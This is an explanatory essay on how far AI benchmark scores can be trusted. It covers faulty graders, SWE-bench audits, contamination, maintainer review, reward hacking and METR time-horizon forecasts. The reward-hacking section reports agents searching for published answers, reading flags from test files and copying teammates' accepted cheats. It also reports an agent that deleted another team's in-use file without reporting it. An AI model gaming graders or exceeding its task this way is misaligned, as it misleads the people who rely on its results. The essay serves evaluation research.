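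Their other examples include a widely used hospital program for detecting sepsis. It did well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of cases and raised alarms for 18% of patients. Mondal and Bhardwaj describe 28 cases in which test results did not match usefulness. These cases show how such mismatches can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how common they are.

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software faults described earlier, is meant to measure how well AI systems fix real faults. All its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page notes under the label "Flawed". The tasks are also small. In the sample METR gave to maintainers, the human fixes changed about 17 lines of code on average, while those in an earlier METR study changed more than 500. A high score is therefore limited evidence that a system can make large changes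 or work in other programming languages.

Marking errors can distort a score even when the tasks are well chosen. Let a be the share of tasks that an agent really solves, r the share of its correct solutions that the grader rejects, and w the share of its wrong solutions that the grader accepts. The measured score is

m = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w.

Suppose a grader rejects 20% of correct solutions and accepts 30% of wrong ones (the figures are invented). An agent that solves 60% of the tasks loses 12 points to wrongly rejected solutions and gains 12 from wrongly accepted ones, so it still scores 60%, even though the grader mismarked 24% of its work. An agent that solves 20% scores 40%, and one that solves 90% scores 75%. The grading errors raise the weaker agent's score, lower the stronger one's, and halve the gap between them from 70 points to 35.

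### Good work marked wrong

In 2025 Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the simulated customer-service test, according to Rabanser and colleagues. Some had the wrong answer in the key, and others were ambiguous. In the worst case, an agent that served all 50 customers correctly would have scored 52%.

When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the faulty tasks, every agent's accuracy rose. Most agents' calibration scores also rose, because an agent that confidently gives a correct solution looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The discarded tasks may also have been harder than the rest, which could explain some of the rise in accuracy.

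Careful checking in advance does not remove all such errors. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original SWE-bench had too many bad tasks. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, so OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark.

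OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks.

The most common problem, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accept only one way of writing the fix. In one task, users wanted a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a function expects. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name. A working patch that uses any other name fails before the tests can check its behavior.

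In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. One such task comes from a human change that fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described fault and still failed.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that solved every other task and none of these would score 84%. Epoch AI had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%. But OpenAI examined only tasks that o3 had trouble with, which is where overly strict tests show up. Tests that accept bad patches would mostly be among the tasks that o3 passed. The audit shows that the benchmark understated what some models could do on these tasks, but it does not establish whether scores were too low overall.

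### Solutions in the training data

*Contamination*, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, raises scores. The software bugs in SWE-bench Verified and their fixes are all public, so models may have seen them in training. To test what models remembered, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns.

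GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of the benchmark. Given a fragment of one task's description, GPT-5.2 identified the method that the human programmer had changed and wrote out the new condition. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave the description and repair of a task from little more than its ID. GPT-5 had access to the solutions while it questioned the models, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much.

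Contamination and overly strict tests make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the task description omits, a model trained on the project's later code has a good chance of passing, while a programmer working only from the description will probably fail. One task in the web framework Django requires the setting `edit_only`. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the setting, placed it in roughly the right version of Django, and predicted that hidden tests would check for new behaviour.

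GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and these account for 6.2 points of its score. It most likely remembered the repairs, though OpenAI does not prove this for each task or estimate how many points contamination adds across the benchmark. A model that remembers a repair might also have found it unaided, so its success does not show whether it could have solved the task without remembering the answer.

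### The replacement

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's pipeline for detecting contamination had found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro. Within eight months, the best score on that benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

OpenAI then audited the replacement benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents investigated each one by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed every suspect task. The agent-assisted review classed 200 tasks as broken and the engineers classed 249, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

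This audit looked for tests that were too lax as well as tests that were too strict. The human reviewers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark was inadequate tests, which let an incomplete repair pass. In the AI-assisted review, the share was 4.1%. Other tasks had misleading descriptions or left out requirements that the tests enforced.

Models can pass some of the broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound ones and nothing else would score 70%, so the top model, at 80.3%, must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be correct work that happened to satisfy a strict test, and others may be incomplete repairs that passed a lax test. The 30% figure is uncertain because nobody closely examined the 445 tasks that the filter had cleared.

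SWE-Bench Pro still recorded a real change, since faulty grading alone is unlikely to explain a 57-point rise on a fixed set of tasks. But the benchmark is a poor guide to how far the best models are from perfect, or to which of two models with similar scores is better.

### What maintainers made of the passing patches

An auditor can tell from reading the tests whether they are fair, but not whether a project's maintainers would accept the patches that pass. METR's March 2026 study, mentioned at the start with the GPT-5 launch, measured this directly.

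Two of the four maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The blind review covered 296 AI patches from GPT-5 and four Claude models, 265 of which had passed the automated grader, and 47 human patches that the projects had merged.

METR put the patches into private copies of the projects as they stood when the fault was reported, and asked maintainers to accept them or request changes, as they usually would. It was lenient in two ways. It removed leftover debugging files from the AI patches, and it told the maintainers to overlook missing tests because nobody had asked the agents to write any. The maintainers did not have their usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests.

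The human patches, of which the maintainers accepted 68%, provide a baseline for the reviewers' own strictness. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge patches for 34% of the tasks, the adjusted score is

34% ÷ 68% = 50%.

In the earlier notation, this adjustment assumes that maintainers reject 32% of good patches (r = 0.32) and never accept a bad one (w = 0), so a = m/(1 − r). If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, the same 34% would imply a true rate of only 41%. But they may have recognised some human patches that had been in their projects for years, which would make the baseline too high and the adjusted scores too low. The baseline also rests on only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted score in the example between 42% and 62%.

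After the adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their scores from the automated grader, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their scores from the grader, so the maintainers' objections were not just about finishing touches.

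The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader far more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not resolve the reported issue. Many tasks that had previously failed the tests passed with Claude Opus 4, but with poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, and GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Claude models. A single pass rate does not show these differences, which matter because a maintainer can tidy an ugly patch more easily than correct one that repairs the wrong thing.

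The study is good evidence that the gap existed for these models, but much weaker evidence that it was growing. The grader's score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rate, but the standard error was 5.5, so chance could account for the difference. When METR kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap appeared to narrow.

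METR also checked whether the grader rejected good patches by showing maintainers 31 patches that had failed it, covering 27 tasks. The maintainers would have accepted a patch for only one of those tasks. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that well over half of the tasks it audited had faulty tests, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and a patch can be bad even if the test that rejected it is unfair. With only 27 tasks in METR's sample, the true rate of wrongly rejected patches could also be nearly one in five.

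A smaller METR study in 2025 had already found that code could pass a project's tests without being fit to merge. That study covered one model and 18 tasks, and METR's own staff reviewed the code. The 2026 study added outside maintainers, blind review and a human baseline, but its tasks were much smaller, so the two studies' results are not strictly comparable. Neither study covers the models of 2026. METR suggests that the gap between passing tests and being fit to merge may help explain why developers in its early-2025 trial worked more slowly with AI. It also warns that maintainers may change their standards as agents write more of the code they review.

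### Passing without doing the work

An agent can also satisfy a grader without doing the task. Researchers call this cheating or *reward hacking*, terms that describe the agent's behavior rather than its motives. NIST, the American standards institute, uses "solution contamination" for a related problem, in which an agent solves a test with information it would not have in the situation the test imitates. Unlike training-data contamination, this happens during the test, for example when an agent looks up the published answer.

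Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, shows how much cheating can add to a score. Kouremetis, who works at the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises. In exercises of this kind, the agent has to break into a system and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Instead, some models searched the internet for published solutions or read the flag from the files of the test software. Of all the passes under ordinary instructions, 37.1% involved cheating. The average pass rate was 41.5%, and the average rate of honest solutions was

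41.5% × (1 − 0.371) ≈ 26.1%.

For some models, the pass rate was up to five times the rate of honest solutions. Cheating can also reverse a ranking. If one agent honestly solves 50 of 100 tasks, and another honestly solves 40 and passes half of the remaining 60 by cheating, the second ranks higher, with 70 passes to 50.

The honest rate may understate the models' ability, because an agent that looked up a flag might have been able to find it without cheating. If cheating had been impossible, the models' average would probably have been between 26.1% and 41.5%.

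The strictest instructions against cheating, which listed forbidden actions and warned of automatic failure, reduced the models' cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more with an anti-cheating prompt than without one. Removing the opportunity to cheat is more dependable than telling models not to. Epoch AI, for example, runs SWE-bench Verified without internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human-written fix.

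Some models cheat far more often than others. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

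| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan also counts failures that don't involve tampering with a score. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A grader that checked only the free space would have recorded a success.

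The margins of error are wide, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The order of the leading models is therefore uncertain, but the gap between them and the models at the bottom is far too large to be chance. The figures describe Gray Swan's scenarios, not rates for everyday use. A newer or more capable product line does not guarantee a good result, since two Google models with neighbouring version numbers are more than 50 points apart.

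Cheating rates measured on agents working alone may not hold for agents working together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat. The effect carried over to new problems on which agents saw no teammates' work. There, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

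All these figures depend on detecting the cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to read its test records, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model can miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants a known loophole in each task so that a program, rather than a human or AI judge, can tell whether an agent used it. The count is reliable for the planted loopholes, but an agent may find others.

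### Weak set-ups and single attempts

A benchmark may understate ability even when its tests are sound, because scores also depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into prompts, tools and attempts. In February 2026 Epoch AI rebuilt its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified, improved the agents' environments and changed the limits on how much text they could process. Important models scored significantly higher when it reran them, so their old scores had partly reflected the limitations of Epoch AI's software.

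Small details of a prompt can also affect whether an agent passes. Epoch AI tells agents not to alter a project's tests. Without that warning, an agent might sensibly rename a function and update the tests to match, then fail because the grader runs the original tests, which use the old name. A human programmer would learn this rule from a colleague or from the first failed check.

The agents in METR's maintainer study had one attempt and received no comments, so they could not learn from feedback. METR suggests comparing the total time that people and agents each need to produce a patch that maintainers accept. An agent that needs three rounds of comments could save a maintainer time overall or waste more than it saves, and a score for first attempts cannot distinguish the two.

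Thorough elicitation can also mislead, by overstating what users will get. If specialists spent weeks tuning a model to reach a high score, that score is weak evidence of how well the same model will work for a customer on the first day.

### The best of 210 answers

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) claim in the subtitle of *The Capability Frontier* that benchmarks miss "82% of model performance". They put the questions from 16 benchmarks to 21 models, ten times each, and asked how well the models could do as a group if someone always picked the best answer.

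The 82% is a reduction in errors, taken from a comparison of the best single model on each benchmark with three increasingly generous ways of combining all 21 models.

| How the answer is chosen | Average score | Average reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one answer | 82.4% | – |
| Most suitable model for each question, one answer | 88.8% | 54% |
| Best of one answer from every model | 91.7% | 66% |
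| Best of ten answers from every model | 95.2% | 82% |

The average score rises by about 13 points, and the average error rate falls from 17.6% to 4.8%, a reduction of 73%. Fowler and colleagues get 82% by calculating the reduction for each benchmark and then averaging, which gives great weight to benchmarks that were already nearly solved. A rise from 97.4% to 100% on one set of simple Python exercises counts as a 100% reduction in errors, while a rise from 35.8% to 77.5% on BigCodeBench, a much harder programming test, counts as only 65%.

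The first improvement, from choosing a suitable model for each question, reflects real differences in models' strengths. The best model overall is often not the best for a particular question. Fowler and colleagues also correct for the inflation that comes from picking whichever model scored higher in a limited number of tries. If two models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the higher of their two observed success rates after ten tries each will average about 59%, though neither model's true rate is above 50%. But their calculation still chooses models using their true success rates on every question, which no user knows.

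The larger improvements depend on something stronger still, a judge that recognises a correct answer every time and costs nothing to run. Fowler and colleagues state both assumptions. GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions with four options each, shows how much such a judge can raise a score. A program that guessed at random ten times per question would pick the right option at least once 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). With a perfect judge to pick out its correct answers, it would score 94% without using any scientific knowledge, the same as the best model that Fowler and colleagues tested.

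The programming benchmarks grade patches with their own tests. A user with a new bug to fix does not have those tests, and OpenAI's audits show that the tests can be wrong. Repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad patch will pass. Suppose no model can do a task, but each bad patch has a 2% chance of passing a lax test. If 21 models make ten attempts each, the chance that at least one of the 210 patches passes is about 99%, and choosing the best output would make the task look solved.

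The approach is also expensive in the simple form that Fowler and colleagues tested, in which every model answers every question. The average cost per question rises from about 17 cents to $9.34. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on computing tasks, the score rises from 40.8% to 74.2% and the cost from $2.61 to $122.89. A company might pay that to repair a serious fault that would otherwise take an engineer a day. Fowler and colleagues believe that asking the models one at a time and stopping at the first good answer would cost much less.

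When a system produces many answers, the user benefits from the best one only if they can identify it. In formal mathematics, a proof checker makes this possible almost ideally. A software team with thorough tests of its own can do it fairly well, although METR's maintainers would have rejected many patches that passed tests. A patient given 210 answers to a medical question, with no way to identify the one right answer, is no better off than before and may be worse off.

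A perfect, free judge is unachievable for most work, so the 95.2% is an upper limit rather than a measured capability. The single-answer score of 82.4% is also the wrong figure for anyone who can check results and make several attempts. Fowler and colleagues propose to include the judge's errors and costs in the calculation in future work. That would replace the upper limit with an estimate of what a particular user could obtain, which would differ between a mathematician with a proof checker and a clerk with ten minutes to read the reply.

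## Time horizons and the forecasts built on them

A benchmark percentage gives little idea of how much work a system can take on, and it stops being useful once the best systems solve nearly every task. METR therefore reports a *time horizon* instead. This is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. In November 2026 the time horizon of leading models was about a working week. METR's method supports a much narrower conclusion than that these models can work unsupervised for a week, as an employee might.

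### From human times to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, writing a script to convert data between formats takes about an hour, and the longest tasks take a working day or more. A program scores every attempt.

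METR first paid skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete the tasks as quickly as they could. The more than 800 timings took 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another person four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

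Agents then attempt the same tasks. In its current procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, each agent gets six runs per task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b · log₂(h / t).

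Here P is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a task is as long as the horizon, the right-hand side is zero and P is 50%. Halving the task's length adds b to the left-hand side, the logarithm of the odds of success.

### Horizons at higher success rates

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and b is 0.6 (an assumed value). An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, and ln 4 is about 1.39. The task length must therefore be halved 1.39 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 2.3 times, from 120 minutes to about 24. The same steps give the other rows.

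| Required success rate | Log-odds | Halvings from 120 minutes | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 120 minutes |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.3 | 24 minutes |
| 95% | 2.94 | 4.9 | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 4.60 | 7.7 | 36 seconds |

The assumed slope is close to that of a real model. According to figures the forum user tdko posted, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.56. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons.

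Epoch AI points out that real tasks often require success rates of 95% or more, with self-driving cars as the classic example, though the right rate varies by task. METR gives several reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, which are harder to design and time. The result would also depend heavily on choices of method and on any broken tasks. If the answer key were wrong for 2% of the short tasks, a perfect agent would score 98% and have no 99% horizon. The 36 seconds in the table is therefore only what the assumed curve implies, far from where data would normally constrain it. METR expects true horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

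### Common misreadings

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a piece of code in one go. An agent that solves 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems has done a one-hour task 1,000 times, however long it runs, because 1,000 people could have shared the work. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

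METR's tasks come from a few technical fields, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day's work in every job. The human times also come from people new to the material. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on some of METR's own programming work, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. At that ratio, an agent that completes a contractor's two-hour task may save a company's own expert only 7 to 24 minutes.

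The 50% is an average over tasks of similar length, though people tend to read it as an even chance on every task. METR reports that among tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, it would solve about 34% of all these tasks five times out of five, compared with 3% for an agent with an even chance on every task. GPT-5 was therefore much closer to the predictable agent in the earlier comparison than to the erratic one, but you can't tell from the horizon which third a task falls into.

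### Messy tasks and other kinds of work

To test how much the tidiness of their tasks mattered, Kwa and colleagues scored the longer ones on 16 "messiness" factors that are more common in real work than in tests, such as limited resources, novelty, and an environment that changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. But they improved at similar rates on both, and there was no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

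Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, for which people had estimated how long each repair would take. Progress was again exponential, with an even shorter doubling time. They suggest the doubling time may be shorter because the estimates were for maintainers who know the code, and so may have understated how long the easier repairs would take a contractor.

These results are good evidence that the trend does not differ greatly between tidy tasks and slightly untidy ones. They are weaker evidence about ordinary jobs, because even the messiest tasks in the suite had written instructions and an automatic score. Agents do noticeably worse when people judge the whole result, as METR's maintainers did. Kwa and colleagues accept that progress could be meaningfully slower across the full range of a software engineer's work.

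Time horizons differ even more between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from existing results on other benchmarks. It corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions and used a separate method for Tesla's self-driving software. It found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, so an agent that can do a day's work of one kind may manage only a few minutes' worth of another.

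Agents' success rates can vary widely even within one company's research department. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents at OpenAI succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models). Some of that difference could come from task length, but a single time horizon for "AI research" would hide it either way.

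### Measurements in 2026

In January 2026 METR introduced a new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, because the old one had too few tasks hard enough to test agents. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. With the new suite, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 109 days under the old one.

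METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the three months to February, already describes the new suite as nearly saturated, even with the extra tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured in February, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When an agent solves most of the longest tasks, there are few failures to show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so one more success or failure can move the estimate by hours. The longest tasks are also the most likely to have human completion times that were guessed rather than measured. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

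METR's further update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a new suite with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the one-week figure is rougher than the 50 minutes reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 (Kwa and colleagues, 2025).

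An agent with a 40-hour horizon would fail half of its week-long projects. If the slope of 0.6 also held at that horizon, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about eight hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes.

For the update, METR also tested models on work that depends on judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving on these tasks too. Claude Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". There are only a few such tasks, and they have no automatic score, so METR cannot yet estimate how fast models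 are improving on them.

### Extending the trend

Forecasters use the horizon mainly for its growth. If it starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, then after T months it is

h(T) = h₀ · 2^(T/d).

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend, they expected it to pass a month of work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Growth since then has been faster. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes about two more doublings, so at 3.6 months each, the horizon would reach a month in 2027.

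Supporters of such forecasts have a good answer to the complaint that METR's tasks are unrealistic. Even a large error in the measured horizon would cause only a modest delay. If the horizon on real work is always ten times shorter than on the suite, real work would reach any given horizon about 3.3 doublings later. That is 23 months if the doubling time is seven months, and 12 months if it is 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues made this argument, writing that even with a tenfold error, agents would be doing days or weeks of software work in under a decade. The argument depends on the ratio between the two horizons staying constant.

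*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) supports the distinction between level and growth. This reanalysis accounted for failed human attempts and for the uncertainty in tasks that only a few people had timed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because successful attempts alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people's times, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It would barely affect the doubling time, because it would multiply every model's horizon by about the same amount. But the doubling time would change if the error grew with task length. For example, if METR gave its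 hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

Other critics question whether the straight line on METR's logarithmic chart means much. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve, since a new model that solves one more task will usually land near the line. The essay also says that METR tends to add models likely to set a record, and that developers are trying to improve on this kind of task.

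This criticism is partly right. If a suite has ten tasks at each doubling of length, solving ten more tasks roughly doubles the horizon, whether from one hour to two or from 16 hours to 32. A steady gain in the number of tasks solved therefore appears as exponential growth in hours, which sounds more dramatic. But the horizon would have stalled if agents had stopped solving more tasks. The point about developers is harder to answer, because training aimed at automatically scored tasks could raise the horizon without improving other work as much.

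Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily at other lengths. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This flat stretch did not speed up growth since early 2025, because the best horizon was already about 50 minutes. It does make some 80% horizons unreliable, including the 24 minutes in the example above, because a slight improvement in an agent could move its 80% horizon from a few minutes to nearly half an hour.

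The pace may also change. *METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 post, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Developers could quickly increase spending on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of their computing budget, so the post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once it was a large part. METR's 3.6-month doubling time is still about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

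Forecasts made from the trend have missed in both directions. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably strong arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by then, but GPT-5's had just been measured at a little over two. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. If November's figure of a working week is comparable, the 24-hour forecast was too low and the 100-hour one may turn out too high, though METR had changed its tasks in between.

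### Tasks that researchers delegate

Data from inside AI companies now allow a rough check on whether the gap between METR's suite and real work is constant. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks from the company's researchers without human intervention. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), success rates rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

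Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly misleading. Naam's figures put the 80% horizon for real research tasks at about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extending METR's measurements with an index of benchmark scores gives estimates 33 and 41 times higher for the same models. Measured against Naam's figures, the forecast in the original *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, is more than 100 times too high. The scenario was already ahead of actual progress in August 2025, when GPT-5's 80% horizon on METR's own tasks was 25 minutes and the scenario's steepest curve reached four hours by the end of the year.

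Measuring the horizon at 80% success makes the gap look larger than measuring it at 50%. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two October figures, taking three hours and six hours as rough typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. That is much longer than 12 minutes, though a working week is still nearly 20 times as long. The 80% figure is also very sensitive to bad tasks. If more than a fifth of the delegated tasks at every length are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, no agent can reach 80% success. METR screens out such tasks by checking that people can do them.

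Naam's claim about growth matters more to forecasters, because it challenges the assumption that the gap is constant. The same rough calculation puts OpenAI's 50% horizon at a little under an hour in March, so it would have doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks. At those rates the gap would keep widening, and the horizon on delegated tasks would reach a month in about 2029 instead of 2027.

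Two pairs of percentages are far too little data to forecast a firm date, and OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the period. Researchers may have learned which jobs to give to agents, in which case the agents improved more slowly than the figures suggest. They may also have started to delegate harder work as the agents got better, which would make the figures understate the improvement. A company could separate these explanations by giving each new model a fixed sample of old delegated tasks along with the current ones.

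## Evidence from paid work, workplaces and deployed systems

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of 240 projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Most of them come from freelancers' past work. Each new model gets the same projects, so it cannot score higher merely because people have started giving it easier work.

### Freelance projects with human judges

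For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) began with the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork. They dropped work that needs a physical presence (such as local photography), takes time to show results (such as raising a website's search ranking) or is hard to judge in a web browser (such as back-end programming), which left 43 categories. They bought samples of past work from 358 experienced freelancers in these fields, at an average of $41 per sample, and added some projects from other sources. The final set, chosen after several rounds of review, covers 23 of Upwork's categories.

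Each project has a brief, input files and the professional's finished work. Half the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and a few took over 100. The median price was $200.

An agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three people compare it with the professional's version and vote on whether it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below a professional standard.

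Manus, the best of the six agents they tested in October 2025, succeeded on about six projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. Those projects had cost $1,720 of the $143,991 total, so Manus succeeded mainly on cheap ones. Many of the failures were crude. Across all agents, about 18% of deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

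The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but almost all the work failed, and two judges who each accepted 3% of it at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The verdicts were probably right, since many of the faults were obvious. But the agreement rate doesn't show how well the judges handle close calls, which are likely to be more common now that agents do much better.

| Agent | Automation rate |
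|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
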